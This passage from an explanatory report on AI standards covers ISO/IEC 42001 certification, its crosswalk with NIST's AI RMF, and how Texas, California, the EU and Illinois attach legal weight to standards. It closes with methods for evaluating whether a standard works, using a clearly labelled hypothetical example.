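Buyers should also check the scope of a certification. Amazon's announcement covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The standard lets an organisation set the boundaries of its own management system. If the system covers only one division, "top management" means the people who run that division. Buyers should ask for the statement of applicability as well as the certificate, to see which controls the company left out and why.

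European standards bodies have also adopted 42001, and Slovenia published its edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), in May 2026. Companies certified to 42001 are still not presumed to comply with the AI Act. Europe is preparing a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

### Comparison with the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's standards page says that NIST made a crosswalk between the AI RMF and 42001 a priority while the standard was still a draft. A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of one document with parts of another, so that an organisation using both does not repeat work. The framework's four functions match the standard by subject approximately as follows.

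| AI RMF function | Closest parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership and support clauses; controls on policy, roles and reporting concerns |
| Map | Context clause; impact assessment; control on intended use |
| Measure | Performance evaluation clause; control on verification and validation |
| Manage | Risk treatment; corrective action; control on communicating incidents |

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than the AI RMF, even where the two cover the same subject. An organisation can choose which of the framework's 72 outcomes to pursue and still say that it uses the AI RMF. To conform to 42001, it has to meet all seven clauses and justify every control it leaves out. The framework is free, while ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51-page standard. Tansy's two-page test record for Measure 2.1 would be useful evidence under the verification and validation control, but neither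 document specifies what error rate the company should accept.

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI RMF may also diverge. The published edition of 42001 requires organisations to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. That requirement was not in the final draft that countries voted on; ISO was adding it to its management system standards generally. The US AI Action Plan has since called for NIST to remove climate change from the AI RMF. In 2024, NIST preferred consensus standards to crosswalks because such standards are more durable and more widely acceptable internationally, although they take much longer to write.

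### Does a certificate make a model safe?

A 42001 certificate is evidence about an organisation. ISO describes the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The company chooses the scope, sets the criteria for acceptable risk and has its own managers accept the risk that remains. It could do all of this conscientiously and still release a dangerous model, because it misjudged the risk or because its managers accepted a risk that the people affected would have refused.

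One argument for process requirements is that they last longer than tests, and the history of 42001 supports this. The public draft came out three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, yet the final standard applies without difficulty to chatbots and AI agents that most of its drafters had never used. A working management system also keeps operating after release, when a model or its users may change, whereas a test result covers only the version tested at the time. NIST considers process-oriented frameworks especially important while the field lacks the metrics for performance-based standards.

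This is a good argument for a process standard, but the certificate is still not evidence about a particular model. A buyer of Tansy would learn from it that the developer probably keeps records and follows up on its mistakes, but would still need the test results. This distinction matters more for a frontier model that could help someone attack a computer network, because the victims could not have read the test results or chosen another supplier.

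Closing the gap would take measurement standards, and SC 42 had few. NIST counted 3 projects focused on measurement among the 28 that SC 42 had published by June 2024, and 4 among the 33 in progress. These dealt with topics such as classification performance, data quality and the robustness of neural networks, but none covered the effects of deployed systems on society.

The shortage also explains why NIST ranked conformity assessment among the topics that needed more work before standardisation. An assessor needs a defined practice to check against, and nobody had yet agreed on one for most aspects of AI performance. NIST mentioned 42001 as an exception because SC 42 was already preparing the rules for its certifiers. AI certification therefore began with management processes, where the requirements were ready, although many buyers would rather know how the product performs.

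SC 42 has since taken on more of this work. The projects that NIST listed in March 2026 include:

- the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI systems, which SC 42 is writing with software-testing specialists and which has two parts on red-teaming;
- ISO/IEC 4213 on performance metrics for classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, and ISO/IEC 23282 on metrics for language tasks;
- ISO/IEC 25570 on assessing reliability;
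- ISO/IEC 42007 on conformity assessment schemes for AI;
- ISO/IEC 42003, guidance on applying 42001.

The red-teaming parts are ambitious, since in 2024 NIST listed red-teaming among the kinds of testing that might need more research before standardisation. If they succeed, auditors will be better able to judge whether a developer attacked its own model competently. Auditors could ask who did the testing, how much access and time the testers had, and whether the developer recorded the attacks that worked. An agreed method would also make developers' results easier to compare. Under 42001, the developer would still decide which results should stop a release.

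## Getting standards used and measuring whether they work

In its 2024 plan, NIST wrote that most AI standards will have to win voluntary adoption, which depends on whether organisations find them useful and can put them into practice. Without making a standard compulsory, customers can add pressure by writing it into contracts, and legislatures can do so by giving a legal defence to companies that follow it, requiring companies to explain how they use it, or telling regulators to presume that those who follow it comply with the law.

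### Purchasing terms

Suppose a bank will buy Tansy, a complaint summariser, only if its model card conforms to a profile that requires test results. The developer can refuse, but it would lose the sale. If it agrees, the card can become part of the contract, and the bank may have a claim if the published error rate is false.

Companies that sell cloud software to US agencies already have to meet security controls from NIST's catalogue, while a company with no federal customers can ignore them. The requirement comes from FedRAMP, the agencies' programme for buying cloud software, which NIST advised on designing (Gross, 2025, *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation*).

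Purchasing terms work best when the buyer is large, knows what to ask for and is itself harmed by a bad product. The people whose letters Tansy summarises have no contract with its developer and no say in what the bank demands.

### A legal defence in Texas

Texas's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after the company has had 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation a court considers curable to $200,000 for one it does not.

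The law protects some defendants who discover their own violations, including companies whose AI practice "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, though the law does not name it.

The NIST clause is poorly drafted and can be read in two ways. It appears in a list of ways to discover a violation and ends with the words "an internal review process". Read literally, it protects a company that finds the violation through an internal review and also follows the framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) presents compliance with the framework as a defence in its own right. On that reading, a company could learn of its violation from a newspaper and still escape liability by showing that it had followed the framework. The literal reading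 seems better, because the wider one gives the words about internal review no purpose.

A court would also have to decide what substantial compliance means for a document of voluntary suggestions. Because the law refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST could change the terms of the defence by revising it, without any vote in Texas.

Documentation helps a company here even before it needs a defence. When the attorney general investigates a complaint, the office can ask for the system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, the metrics used to evaluate it and its known limitations. A good model card would contain most of this information.

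### A duty to explain in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

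The law requires a developer to describe its approach, so a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided against it. But the law also requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids it to make materially false statements about doing so. Once a company writes into its framework that it follows a standard, the state can hold it to that commitment, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such commitments to a minimum.

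SB 53 is firmer about public documentation. A frontier developer releasing a new model must publish its intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card containing all this satisfies the requirement. The default profile in NIST's documentation draft, by contrast, only recommends a statement of intended use. Tansy's small developer falls well outside the California law.

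Federal guidance could also become binding in California on a company that chooses to follow it. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document on incident reporting if its terms are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that opts to follow the designated document counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, but breaks state law if it then fails to follow it.

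### A presumption of compliance in the European Union

The EU gives standards more legal weight. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards that cover these requirements. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, as the Commission set out in its request for the AI standards. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to prove that its system meets the requirements without the help of that presumption.

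The first of these standards is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. The system must include a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the European draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), means compliance. The draft also includes definitions specifically for terms relating to the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered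 similar topics, but it lets each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Suppose Tansy's developer sold a version that ranked job applicants. Under 42001, its managers could accept some rate of wrongful rejections as a business risk if they had also considered the effect on applicants. Under the Act, their approval would not determine whether the risk to applicants' rights was acceptable.

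EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything", because standards for most of the other requirements were still unfinished. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for public enquiry only in May 2026. A draft on logging, transparency and human oversight went out the same month, more than 15 months after the due date of 12 February 2025 listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

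CEN and CENELEC had tried to make up time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well at the enquiry stage. The committee publishes the first version, then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next one. Companies could therefore rely on the first version for a presumption of compliance even if a critic had correctly identified a flaw in it during the enquiry.

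The delays also changed the law. High-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Nine days before the first date, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites the "delayed preparation of standards" among its reasons for amending the Act. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

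The Commission had proposed to start the countdown to the law taking effect only once it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. They were probably right, because the plan would have made the start of a safety law depend on when a committee finished its work, and companies on that committee might have preferred to wait.

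However, fixed dates leave little slack. iTeh lists the transparency standard for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes about three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have another three months to apply it before the duties begin.

Because of the presumption, it also matters more who writes the standards and whether outsiders can see the process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission on 27 November.

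### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, so Illinois will soon need agreed criteria for them.

An audit compares evidence with criteria, so its result depends on where the criteria come from. Imagine two companies whose models each raise novices' success rate on a dangerous biological task by 15 percentage points. One company's framework forbids release above 10 points and the other's above 25, and both companies release their models. If auditors check each company only against its own framework, they will report a violation only by the company with the stricter limit. Companies would soon learn to set loose or vague limits.

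With a common standard, auditors could check both companies against the same limit. Even without agreement on a limit, a standard could specify how developers run the test and what evidence auditors need. There is not much time, because NIST's uplift guidance is still a draft and an international standard begun in December 2026 would appear in April 2030 if it took as long as ISO/IEC 42001.

### Developers' frameworks as a rival route

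Frontier developers use safety frameworks that they write themselves. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches one. Companies also write guidance together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. California's legislature called publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice". Joint guidance from the main developers would presumably count as industry-consensus practice under SB 53, so the companies can help write the practices they have to report on.

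There is a good case for letting the frameworks become the standard. Developers have the most experience testing frontier models, and they can revise a framework within weeks when a new capability appears. A committee starting from scratch would probably copy much of their work. Gross quotes Anthony Habayeb, cofounder of the AI governance company Monitaur, who argued that builders have a business reason to follow safety guidelines because skipping tests leads to worse systems.

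That argument is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. A company loses customers if its model summarises letters badly, but it may lose none if the model helps a stranger attack a hospital's network. The company also sets its own thresholds, and SB 53 lets it change them as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The legislature praised the frameworks but also found that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient.

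Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. The standards could draw on practices that emerge from industry commitments, including minimum safety measures. This seems the better division of labour, because developers would supply much of the content and others would have a say in the minimum measures.

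The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial step towards a standard, and the AI Act lets providers of the most capable models rely on it until a harmonised standard exists. Companies that sign the code write their own frameworks, but the code prescribes what these must cover. One measure, for example, requires a company to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Even this measure needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for it. Auditors working from a short description of good practice should therefore expect disputes about what it means.

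### How to measure what a standard achieves

Governments are attaching legal consequences to AI standards with little evidence that standards work. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. Research on other kinds of standards is mostly descriptive. Lane attributes these gaps to poor data and a habit of treating publishing a standard as the goal.

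Lane proposes tracking a standard through five steps, from the resources that go into it to the results people want from it. The table shows these steps for a documentation standard, with possible measures for each.

| Step | For a documentation standard | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, research, existing model cards | Hours given; range of people involved |
| Activities | Drafting, comment rounds, votes | Time taken; comments resolved |
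| Outputs | The published standard | Date and scope of publication |
| Outcomes | Developers publish conforming cards and buyers use them | Share of models with a conforming card |
| Goals | Buyers choose suitable models and trust them for good reasons | Share of purchases that buyers later abandon |

The standards body controls the inputs, activities and outputs. To learn whether the standard affected later outcomes, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by studying a comparison group that may use no standard or a different one.

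Lane's main example is data integration, which means combining records from several sources. It requires deciding whether "J. Smith" in one file is the same person as "Jane Smith" in another. Matching two files of 100 rows takes 10,000 comparisons, and matching two files of a million rows takes a trillion, so organisations increasingly use AI for the job. In health care, a hospital, a laboratory and an insurer may each identify a patient differently, and a wrong match puts one person's medical history into another's record. In social services, a poor match can lead an agency to refuse benefits to someone who is entitled to them.

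A standard could give agencies common terms for matching methods, benchmarks for errors in training data, or a consistent way to report and justify the accuracy measure they chose. An evaluator could then check whether agencies using the standard had fewer faults, deployed faster or wrongly denied services to fewer people than a sector that had not adopted it. Lane's example is a sketch, and she reports no results from it. She notes that economists and medical researchers have used the approach's methods widely, but nobody has yet applied the approach to any standard.

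### An invented evaluation

Suppose some developers adopt a new standard for model cards, and an evaluator records the percentage of purchases that buyers abandon within a year because the model does not suit the job.

| Abandoned purchases per 100 | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Non-adopters | 24 | 24 | 20 |

After publication, adopters have 8 fewer abandoned purchases per 100 than non-adopters. That comparison is misleading because adopters already had 4 fewer per 100 the year before. Comparing adopters with their own earlier rate also gives a drop of 8, from 20 to 12, but non-adopters improved too, perhaps because models got better in general.

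A difference-in-differences estimate deals with both problems by subtracting the non-adopters' improvement from the adopters': (20 − 12) − (24 − 20) = 4. The standard appears to have prevented 4 abandoned purchases per 100.

Even this estimate may be wrong, because companies chose whether to adopt. In the previous year, before the standard existed, adopters improved by 4 while non-adopters did not improve. If adopters were companies that had started investing in testing and customer support, they would probably have pulled ahead by another 4 anyway, in which case the standard achieved nothing. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between the groups, but it is reliable only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the standard.

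An evaluator could get better evidence if companies did not choose for themselves whether to adopt the standard. Suppose a government required conforming cards only for contracts above $250,000. Contracts just above and just below that threshold should be similar in other ways, so a difference in their results would be more convincing evidence of the cards' effect, as long as suppliers had not split contracts to stay under the threshold.

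The choice of outcome also matters. Counting reported faults could make a good standard look harmful, because buyers who know a model's weaknesses may notice and report more of them. Lane similarly warns that systematic errors have to be measured in a way that suits the setting. She also points out that products often draw on several standards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one, and she notes that returns on agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to appear. But at one point she writes that consensus standards "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, which is what an evaluation should test.

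The approach suits common errors in widely used systems. It would be much less useful for frontier safety, where there are only a few large developers and the worst outcomes are rare. Lane accepts that some evaluations will fail for lack of cases. For frontier models, evaluators would probably have to study intermediate results, such as whether audits find problems before release and whether companies then delay the release.

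### What adoption figures leave out

Adoption is the easiest outcome to look for, but still hard to measure. Lane suggests counting downloads, purchases and citations, surveying potential users, and checking whether published material follows the standard. Each count can overstate or understate use. Anyone can download the AI RMF for free, including students and consultants who will never apply it, while one purchased copy of ISO/IEC 42001 may guide a whole company. Certificates are easier to count, but a company can follow 42001 without being certified.

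Survey results depend on what people mean by "use". Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee in June 2025 that his company followed many of the recommendations in NIST's AI guidance. In a survey, Moveworks would count as a user of the AI RMF, and so would a company that had only mentioned the framework in a slide presentation. Companies with governance staff are also more likely to answer a survey about governance. And a company that wants the legal defence Texas offers for following the framework has a reason to say that it does, whether or not it has changed how it tests its models.

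An evaluator of a documentation standard can avoid some of this by reading the model cards directly. But the basic template in NIST's draft doesn't require test results, so 90% of cards could conform to it without reporting any.
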